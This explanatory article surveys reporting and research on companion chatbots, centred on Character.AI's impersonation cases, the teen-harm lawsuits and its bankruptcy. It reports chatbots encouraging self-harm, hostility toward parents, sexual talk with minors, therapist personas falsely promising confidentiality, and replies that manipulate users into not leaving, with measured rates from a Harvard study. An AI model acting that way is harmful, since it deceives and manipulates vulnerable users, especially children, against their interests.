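# Wired's coverage of AI companion chatbots, Character.AI and harm to users

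## Companion chatbots and Wired's early reporting, to October 2024

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than to get a task done. It plays a persona with a name, personality and backstory that the company or the user has written. Preteens and teenagers are heavy users, according to NYU, and the companies present the products as a source of emotional support.

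Wired, an American technology magazine, has reported on people impersonated by companion chatbots, users who became attached to one, and users whose delusions a chatbot seemed to feed. Several of the stories concern Character.AI, a Californian company whose site let anyone publish a persona for strangers to talk to. These events are relevant to a dispute in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Some people think they show that AI products are already injuring users and other people. Others think that something else caused the harm and the chatbot was merely present, or they blame ordinary lapses in running a website.

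### How a persona works

Every persona runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model has no fixed character. Before each reply, the company's software assembles a document called the prompt, and the model writes what comes next.

Character.AI released the tool it built for this job, and its documentation, PyPI's *Prompt Poet*, includes sample prompts. A typical one opens with an instruction that gives the model its name and a rule of conduct, such as being helpful and never harmful to humans. The earlier messages follow, each labelled with its sender, and then the user's newest message. The last line holds only the character's name and a colon, so the most likely continuation is something that character would say. The model writes this reply, the software shows it to the user, and the next turn starts with a new prompt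 that includes it.

In a post on prompt design for Character.AI, translated into Chinese as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, James Groeneveld wrote that prompts in the live product draw on the character, the persona the user has adopted, "pinned" memories and the whole conversation history, among other things. The company was building billions of prompts a day.

A model can take in only so much text at once, though. When a conversation outgrows the limit, Prompt Poet cuts the oldest messages first. It cuts more of them than it has to, because keeping the start of the prompt unchanged for several turns lets the company reuse computation it has already done. If a user talks to the same persona for months, the early weeks will therefore drop out of the prompt, unless the software has saved something from them separately.

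Stored memory lets a chatbot bring up details from earlier conversations. In *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*, Landwehr, Doggett and Weber describe one system that condenses raw text into short memories and retrieves the relevant ones when the character has to reply. Suppose a user tells a persona called Mara on Monday, "My dog Biscuit is having an operation on Thursday." The software saves this fact. When the user types only "hi" on Friday, the software adds the saved fact to the prompt, and Mara answers, "How is Biscuit? I was worried about him all night." The question draws on the stored memory, but the model made up the worry, since it did nothing between the two messages. To the user, both sentences read as if Mara had been thinking about her.

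Users wrote the personas on Character.AI. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they did so, drawing on the profiles of 5.76 million personas collected between April and August 2025. A creator had to supply only a name of up to 20 characters and an opening message. A tagline, a description and a "definition" were optional, but the definition could run to 32,000 characters of backstory and instructions. New personas were public unless the creator chose otherwise.

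To find out which of these fields reached the model, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, put the age 21 in a single field of each, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so each field apparently affects the replies. They then made 50 more copies with contradictory ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions a profile contained, the more likely the model was to give an age that appeared nowhere in it. A persona's creator therefore influences the model without fully controlling it, and the model may invent details where the profile is incomplete or contradictory.

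### Character.AI and its users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where Shazeer was a lead author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Business Insider reporter Matthew Loh recounts in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that they had worked on a chatbot at Google and left when the company declined to release it. They wanted their new company to let the public make the bots. In March 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million, valuing Character.AI at $1 billion.

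In August 2024 both founders returned to Google, along with about a fifth of the staff. Loh puts the deal with Google at $2.7 billion and writes that Google acquired the company's models, while Adweek's *Character.AI Deletes Avatar of Murdered Girl After Admitting a Policy Violation* (2024), citing Axios, describes a non-exclusive licence and a buyout of investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Character.AI remained a separate company under an interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, who told the Financial Times on 2 October that it would stop building its own large language model and focus on the chatbots.

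By then the site had more than 20 million monthly users, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Adweek. Adweek put the number of personas at 100 million, while Kieserman and colleagues, writing later, used a figure of 18 million. Either number is too large for staff to have read each profile before it went live.

The word "companion" only partly describes how people used the personas. Kieserman and colleagues coded the profiles of 1,468 of the most popular personas and found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user. In 18% the character's attachment was jealous, obsessive or controlling, and 22% involved violence or abuse. In a random sample of 1,000 personas, the shares were 51%, 9% and 12%. The profiles show what creators wanted, but the researchers did not see the conversations. Many users wanted romantic fiction or a story to write together, and others wanted comfort.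 The site offered all of them open-ended chat, in which a conversation with a persona has no fixed story or end point.

At the time, Character.AI admitted users from the age of 13. Nobody outside the company could count its teenage users directly, but Kieserman and colleagues used the characters' ages as a clue. Among the randomly sampled personas that stated an age, 28% included a character between 13 and 17, which the researchers took as a sign of a young user base. This is weak evidence on its own, since adults also write school stories, but it is consistent with what NYU reports about teenage demand.

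### The Crecente case

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high school student in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, set up a nonprofit in her name to prevent teen dating violence and kept a Google alert for mentions of her. Early on 2 October 2024, the alert led him to a Character.AI profile with her name and yearbook photograph.

The profile presented Jennifer as a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character" who could talk about video games, technology and popular culture, and as an expert in journalism. None of that was true of her, but it fits her uncle, Brian Crecente, who founded the gaming news site Kotaku and co-founded a rival, Polygon. Futurism thought an AI model had probably confused the two, but nobody has published what the creator typed in, and a person who copied from the wrong page could have produced the same profile.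 A counter on the page showed at least 69 chats, but nothing there indicated that the girl in the picture had been a real person.

Drew Crecente wrote to Character.AI through its support form, asking it to delete the persona, keep its data on whoever had made it, and stop anyone from creating another. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother posted about the persona on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers, and within an hour and a half the company replied there that the persona broke its impersonation rules and was being deleted. The Daily Dot (2024) tried to message the persona for its own story and found the page already gone. Drew Crecente told Loh that days later he had still heard nothing further from the company, and that most people in his position do not have a brother with a background in journalism.

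The news broke on X. Futurism credits Adweek with the first press report, and the Daily Dot and Business Insider followed within days. Drew Crecente then gave a longer interview to The Washington Post in the middle of the month.

The case is mainly evidence that the company published personas before checking them. The company confirmed that the persona existed and broke its rules. The distress of the father, Drew Crecente, is well documented, and Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, told Loh that an unexpected likeness of a dead relative can be very painful even many years later. But Crecente was not a user and never chatted with the persona; he was hurt by its profile page. No transcript of the 69 chats is public either, so the case provides very little evidence of how the model behaved in conversation.

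### What Wired added

Wired did not break the Crecente story, but by 15 October it had published its own investigation into how many other people this had happened to. This account of the investigation relies on summaries in two other outlets, not on Wired's own text. According to Newser's *Dad Discovers Murdered Daughter Is Now a Chatbot* (2024), Wired found several personas made without the consent of the people they portrayed, including women who already faced harassment online.

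The persona of Crecente, a murdered girl, might have been one user's cruelty or carelessness. Personas of living women who already had harassers suggest that the product could be used for harassment, because a harasser could create one in minutes, attach a photograph and leave strangers to talk to it. We can't tell from "several" how often this happened, and later research does not supply a rate. Kieserman and colleagues started from an index of personas that Character.AI had published, and noticed that it lacked popular impersonations of real people, such as Elon Musk. They widened their search, but warn that some popular types may still be missing.

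The company said it enforced a ban on impersonation. Its terms prohibited "deepfakes or impersonation of any kind", and a spokesperson told Loh that staff moderated personas proactively and in response to reports, using industry-standard and custom blocklists (lists of forbidden words and names). But the site had many Elon Musk and Nicki Minaj personas, so the company plainly did not apply the ban as written. A blocklist also stops only the names someone has added to it, and a private person's name is unlikely to be added until after the first complaint. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected in The Washington Post that the company was relying on people it had already hurt to find violations while it made money from the traffic.

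Removing a persona after a complaint could also be slow. The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024), a short notice of Wired's investigation, reports that investigating and removing a persona sometimes took a week. In 2025, Kieserman and colleagues reported a persona whose profile described it as a paedophile and found it still online several months later.

A persona that stays up for a week can upset the person it portrays, but the other main point The Verge took from Wired was that experts doubted a short-lived persona would amount to "harm" in the sense a court requires. A plaintiff generally has to show a specific injury, such as lost income, a damaged reputation or severe distress that someone caused deliberately or recklessly. Drew Crecente's letter to the company, which Brian Crecente gave to the Daily Dot, alleged intentional infliction of emotional distress. Intent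 would have been hard to prove against a company that deleted the persona on the day it heard of it.

The most obvious alternative is the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name and image, usually for commercial purposes. *Digital Purgatory and the Rights of the Dead*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that in the United States this right comes from state law and varies widely between states. The variation matters most for people who have died, like Jennifer Crecente, because the ordinary right to privacy ends at death and only some states let a family enforce publicity rights afterwards. New York has protected the publicity rights of the dead since 2021. Tennessee passed a law against AI copies of people's voices in 2024, and Illinois passed one in 2025 covering digital replicas of voice, image and likeness. Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins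 and the Right of Publicity*, which surveys these laws, warns that even a person in a protective state may have little recourse if another state's law governs the case. Someone impersonated by an anonymous user cannot know in advance which state's law will apply.

It was also unclear whom to sue. Character.AI's policies disclaimed responsibility for the material that users put into their personas, and federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post. But a user had written only the persona's profile, while the company's own model generated every reply, and in 2024 it was not settled whether the protection covered such replies. Vincent Conitzer, of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, told Loh that the persona was not quite impersonation, since visitors could see it was an AI, and not parody either. He considered it an open question how far a company is responsible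 for what its users create.

Deleting personas one at a time did not end the practice. That October, the BBC found chatbots of two dead British teenagers on the site: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide-related content online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered in 2023. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported personas of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager whose mother was by then suing Character.AI over his death.

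## The lawsuits against Character.AI, October 2024 to December 2026

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued over his death in October 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the lawsuit the first of its kind and credits The New York Times with breaking the story. Fortune found personas of Setzer in March 2025.

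### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia alleged that her son spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with several personas, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She said that he withdrew from his family during that time and that his schoolwork suffered. She blamed the app's design and said the company had built chatbots that passed for people, offered them to children without adequate safeguards, and failed to warn parents.

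Her main legal theory was product liability, which holds makers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. She also brought claims for negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among others. She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which she said had contributed to the technology. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and had added a pop-up that sends users to a crisis line when they mention self-harm. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

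The published chat excerpts can be read in more than one way. In one excerpt, Setzer wrote about suicide and the persona, in character, told him not to hurt himself. In the last exchange, he wrote of coming home to the persona, and it urged him to do so. Garcia took this as encouragement to die. The company's defenders can answer that the words are ordinary romantic dialogue and that nothing in them shows what he meant.

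But Setzer had already raised suicide with the same persona, and a person who remembered that would probably have stopped the role-play. Those earlier messages may no longer have been in the prompt when the model wrote its final reply. Nobody has published that prompt, so we can't tell whether the messages were missing or the model had them and continued the role-play anyway. Either would be a safety failure, the first in the software around the model and the second in the model itself.

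### What the May 2025 ruling decided

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

Character.AI had argued that its app was a service and that product liability law did not apply to it. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions in the conversations. A missing age check is fairly clearly a defect in the app. A persona's declarations of love are harder to classify, because the company designed the system that produces them but they reach the user as words.

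The company also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It compared the chats to films, songs and video games, whose makers have often defeated suits blaming them for a suicide or a killing. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She reasoned that the defendants had pointed to similarities with other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as expression.

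The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Drew Crecente's letter had also raised. She allowed the claims against Google to proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI's product and had knowingly assisted the company. She also let Garcia gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

Conway left the question of whether chatbots have free speech rights open for later in the case, although newspapers widely reported her order as a decision that they have none. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death, and other courts did not have to follow her. She also did not decide whether websites' federal protection extends to a chatbot's replies, since Character.AI had not relied on it in its motion.

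### The Texas families

Two more families sued in federal court in Texas in December 2024, one over a 17-year-old boy with autism and the other over an 11-year-old girl who had started using the app at nine. The boy's parents alleged that chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family. When he complained about limits on his screen time, one replied that it was not surprised by news stories of children who kill their parents. The girl's family alleged that the chatbots had exposed her to sexual conversations for years.

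The Texas plaintiffs asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed it. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but said it wanted to give users a safe space and was building a separate model for teenagers.

The screen-time reply is easier to assess than the exchange in Florida, because the parents included a screenshot of it in their complaint. The reply is hostile to the parents however it is read, but the court never heard expert evidence on how much it changed the boy's behaviour. The case also widened the range of alleged injuries. Neither Texas child had died, and the claims covered self-harm, aggression and early exposure to sex.

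### The chief executive's interview with Wired

No original Wired reporting on the court cases can be confirmed. In August 2025, the magazine published an interview with Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive who had become Character.AI's chief executive that June. This account of the interview is second-hand. Anand said the company had given up its founders' aim of building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and was now an entertainment business with 20 million users.

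Later documents support much of this. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, recalls that the founders had promised "personalized superintelligence". By 2026 the company was telling a court that it saved money by adapting other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the same court papers, in which the company calls itself an "entertainment platform".

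"Entertainment" was a useful label in court, where the company compared its chats to films and games. It fits the romance and adventure personas well enough but fits the therapists badly, because a user who believes a session is confidential is not treating it as entertainment. When two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested the site, a persona posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from a court filing by the states.

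Anand described safety as work that the company could never regard as finished. By then it had launched the separate model for under-18s, a notice after an hour of use, reminders that the characters are not real, and a weekly activity email for parents. These were real changes, and all of them came after Garcia sued. Other people tested within weeks whether they worked.

### Tests and testimony in September 2025

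The American parents' group ParentsTogether Action and the child safety campaign Heat Initiative published the largest test that September. Adult researchers posed as children on accounts registered to minors and talked to 50 personas for 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

| Type of interaction | Count |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
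| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The test shows that the safeguards for teenagers often failed at the time, since the company treated the test accounts as belonging to minors. It does not show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter such responses, because the researchers chose the personas and knew what they were looking for. The categories also range from sexual talk with a supposed child to a chatbot pleading with the user to stay. Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, said the groups had not consulted the company, so he could not comment on how they had designed the tests.

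Futurism's reporters had found similar gaps soon after Garcia sued. They found many personas devoted to suicide, some advertised as skilled in preventing it. Harrison Dupré writes that in practice the personas led users into role-play that romanticised suicide, and that one tried to talk the reporters out of contacting a crisis line. This sample was also small and hand-picked, but a safeguard should block that reply whichever persona the reporters chose.

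On 16 September 2025 Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee, as did the mother of the Texas boy, under the name Jane Doe. Garcia said the company had not let her see all of her son's final messages because it claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Doe said the company had forced her family into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, by citing terms her son had accepted at 15. She also said it had argued that its liability was capped at $100. A company spokesperson denied that it had ever offered her $100 or claimed such a limit in her case.

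The mothers' testimony adds detail about their children and about how the company fought the suits. It is weaker evidence of causation, because both women were describing a decline they had watched from outside the conversations, and nobody cross-examined them. Anand's account of steady improvement and the mothers' account of an evasive company could both be accurate, since they concern different years of the product and a company can strengthen its filters while its lawyers resist every claim. The ParentsTogether figures are harder to reconcile with Anand's account because they date from the same summer as his interview.

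More families sued that month, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first capped their use at two hours a day, then closed the feature to them by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and follow structured stories with their characters. The company also introduced age checks that combined its own estimates with an outside verification service.

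In its announcement, Character.AI called the steps "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) and cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. The company admitted no fault. But it withdrew free conversation for minors after spending a year adding filters, warnings and a separate model, which suggests it no longer expected those measures to make the feature acceptably safe, or at least to satisfy the regulators.

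Anand said that less than a tenth of users were under 18. State attorneys general later counted 21 million accounts in the United States, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, which is about the same share. Both figures depend partly on the age people gave at sign-up, so they leave out children who claimed to be adults.

It is still unknown whether the excluded teenagers moved to less moderated apps, because nobody appears to have published data tracking them between services. They had alternatives. In a survey published that July by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. But the survey predates the restriction, so it cannot show what happened afterward. Some teenagers may have switched, some may have got past the age check, and others may have stopped. If most switched, the restriction moved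 the risk to companies that parents and regulators watch less closely.

### Settlements and the Kentucky suit

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) counts five lawsuits, including Garcia's. According to Jones, the court did not dismiss Garcia's case until October.

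The settlements ended the best chance of testing in court what caused the deaths. A jury would have seen the full chat logs and the company's internal messages, and heard rival experts on causation. Companies settle both weak and strong claims to avoid legal fees and bad publicity, so the agreements are poor evidence either way. The May 2025 order remains as one judge's view of what Garcia was entitled to try to prove.

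Kentucky sued the same month, becoming the first state to do so. Until then, attorneys general had mostly written letters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* lists an August 2025 letter from 44 of them accusing leading AI companies of letting chatbots have sexualised conversations with minors and encourage drug use. Kentucky asked the court for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations.

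A state suing under consumer protection law can win by proving that the company misled the public about safety or broke rules on children's data. It generally does not have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky's attorney general alleged that Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. The company states in its documentation, which Jones cites, that it trains on users' interactions, so that part is not in dispute. The consent and concealment claims remain allegations.

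An unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint became public in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a joint filing in which other states rely on the complaint for figures from the company's own records, including a total of more than 21.6 million US accounts.

### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Colin Adams was chief executive by then. The company attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

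Character.AI's finances suggest that it failed mostly because computing cost more than it earned, rather than because of the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny gives figures from Adams's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said legal costs had contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

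The company then moved to sell its assets at auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened the bidding for the app and its user data at $10 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and that the contract named no owner or investors. Under pressure from the judge, the company disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid.

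Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The chats included sexual conversations with children and conversations about suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. The states also pointed out that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score if the company had flagged the user. They complained that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

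The risk scores are relevant to safety as well as privacy because they show that Character.AI had some way to identify users it thought were in danger or dangerous. A court deciding whether the company had neglected a known risk would care a great deal about when the scoring began and what staff did about high scores.

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner of the bankruptcy auction, with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, which did not include the app or the chat histories.

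Character.AI answered the privacy objections in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the buyer would keep running the service, user data would transfer only so that people could keep their accounts, and no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would transfer. This large concession may not cover children who registered as adults. The sale also includes the AI models, and Jones argues that deleting chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data.

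As of 6 December 2026, the sale is not final. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month if he approves them.

The bankruptcy filing left the remaining claims in a weaker position. Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer laws, as Kentucky's does, but has to collect any money through the bankruptcy. There may be little to collect. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million, and the two deals would bring in at most about $45 million in cash.

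The company has also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people with claims over past injuries would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. An injunction against the old company might not bind the new owner either, which helps explain why the states want safety terms in the sale. In October, 40 attorneys general told the court of their concerns. They allege that chatbots posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexual and violent conduct, and encouraged children to hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

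Google is not bankrupt, and the freeze does not ordinarily protect a co-defendant. A family that sues now could still pursue Google on the theory that Conway allowed in 2025, but would have to prove that Google helped build the product and that the product caused the harm, neither of which Garcia got to put to a jury.

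## Wired on love and emotional dependence, 2025 and 2026

While families were suing Character.AI over its effects on children, Wired also reported on adults in love with companion chatbots. In mid-2025 it published a feature by Sam Apple, a science writer at Johns Hopkins University, who had spent a weekend away with three people and their AI partners. This account of the feature is second-hand, based on Futurism's summary and on passages in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sam Apple reports on love in the age of artificial intelligence* and on Longreads, a site that recommends magazine journalism.

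### A weekend with three AI partners

Apple wanted to know whether people in serious relationships with AI partners love as deeply as people in other relationships, whether the couples cheat or break up, and how people carry on knowing that they could lose their partner if a company shut down. He rented a holiday house in rural Pennsylvania and invited three people he had talked to online, Eva, Alaina and Damien. He planned for them to do what other couples do on such trips, like gossip around a fire, watch films and play risqué party games.

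Eva's partner was Aaron, a persona on the companion app Replika. On the second morning, Apple learned that she was also seeing several personas on a rival app, Nomi, because Aaron did not satisfy her sexually. Eva and Alaina, whose partner was named Lucas, took their relationship troubles to ChatGPT. Damien had a partner, Xia, and a therapist, Dr. Matthews, on the app Kindroid. Xia's persona is an AI, but Dr. Matthews's is a human, and Damien warned that the therapist "might be really confused" if anyone told him otherwise.

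Towards the end of the weekend, Damien broke down while talking to Apple. He was sad that he could never be with Xia physically, and he also spoke of the traumas and mental health problems that had led him to AI companionship. Apple felt guilty about having brought his subjects to this point, and his questions may have contributed to the breakdown. He wrote that once people start to think and talk about these relationships, it is "hard for anyone not to feel unmoored".

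The three argued most about how real their partners were, which mixes two questions. One is whether Xia has any inner life. That is a question about language models, and nothing that happened in the house could answer it. The other is whether the attachment people feel is real. The feature is good evidence that it is, because Damien's distress was real whether or not Xia has an inner life.

A feature like this can show that such relationships exist, how they work from day to day, and what reasons people give for them. It can also correct the stereotype that users mistake chatbots for people. Someone can talk to one persona as an AI and another as a human on the same app, and know that both are software. But Apple chose three people who were willing to spend a weekend with a journalist, and he had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how common their experience is, or whether Damien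 would have been better or worse off without Xia.

### How many people form a bond

After talking to Xia on the phone, Apple concluded that people have "no chance at all" of resisting today's chatbots. Surveys so far suggest that most people do resist. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes a 2026 survey in the United States and Britain by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship, but under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond, and no other age group had a higher rate. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 6% said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot.

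Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary widely because pollsters define it differently. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with language models. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with the help of Claude, objects that this definition includes people who only wanted amusement. The article cites a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

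The questions about bonds are closer to Apple's subject. But people may be embarrassed to admit to a bond, and many of those who said no had perhaps never used a companion app for long. Even 6% of American adults would be more than 15 million people.

### How dependence could form

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to stop and crowds out other parts of life. A user can bond with a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) explains the risk of dependence using attachment theory, which describes how people seek out someone reliable when they are distressed. On this account, several features of a companion chatbot could each make the user a little more reliant on it.

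The most basic is that the chatbot is always available. A friend may be asleep or busy, but a lonely user can open the app at any hour, feel better, and learn to open it again. There is good evidence that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, so users had to come back for it. Users also name availability as a reason for using the apps. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. About half described it as a friend they valued because it was always there, did not judge them or was good to talk to. But it is only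 a hypothesis that availability turns relief into dependence. To test it, researchers would have to limit some randomly chosen users to certain hours and compare them with the rest.

Agreement may strengthen the habit, since a companion that takes the user's side and never loses patience could make ordinary company feel like hard work. The closest experimental evidence is about warmth, which often comes with agreement but is not the same thing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very affectionate, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions for five-to-ten-minute conversations every weekday for four weeks.

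Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, the feeling of being understood by 10, and the wish for future AI companionship by 6. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Of all participants, 23% came to want their AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. About one extra person followed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

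Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the most affectionate one put people off. Warm versions also made people 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. This complicates the argument in Apple's holiday house, because people's sense of whether an AI is real depends partly on its tone.

Most of the evidence suggests that memory does little to deepen attachment, even though a persona that brings up last week's bad news appears to know the user. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it, but it had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing. Four weeks may have been too short for shared history to matter. People who have been with a persona for longer do react strongly when a company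 changes it. After Replika removed erotic role-play, users posted about sadness and loss. In a survey De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. This grief is evidence of attachment, which is not necessarily harmful.

Finally, the chatbot can prompt the user to keep talking. De Freitas suggests that a persona that acts hurt appeals to the user's wish to look after others as well as their wish for comfort, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. There is direct evidence that chatbots do this and that it prolongs conversations, but not yet that it creates dependence.

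### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

According to news aggregator listings, Wired covered a Harvard Business School study of AI companions in October 2025. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

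On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to users' goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, had none. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

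Some of these replies are plainly coercive, such as a persona grabbing the user's arm. But the largest group, about a third, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. The researchers also didn't establish why the chatbots replied this way. A company might have instructed them to, or training might have favoured replies that keep people talking. On Character.AI, the persona's creator might also have written a clingy character on purpose.

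De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
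| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". That increase is from a very low base, because hardly anyone sent another message when the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye. Even the most effective manipulative reply held people for only about 80 extra seconds. They stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among those who wrote back to a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

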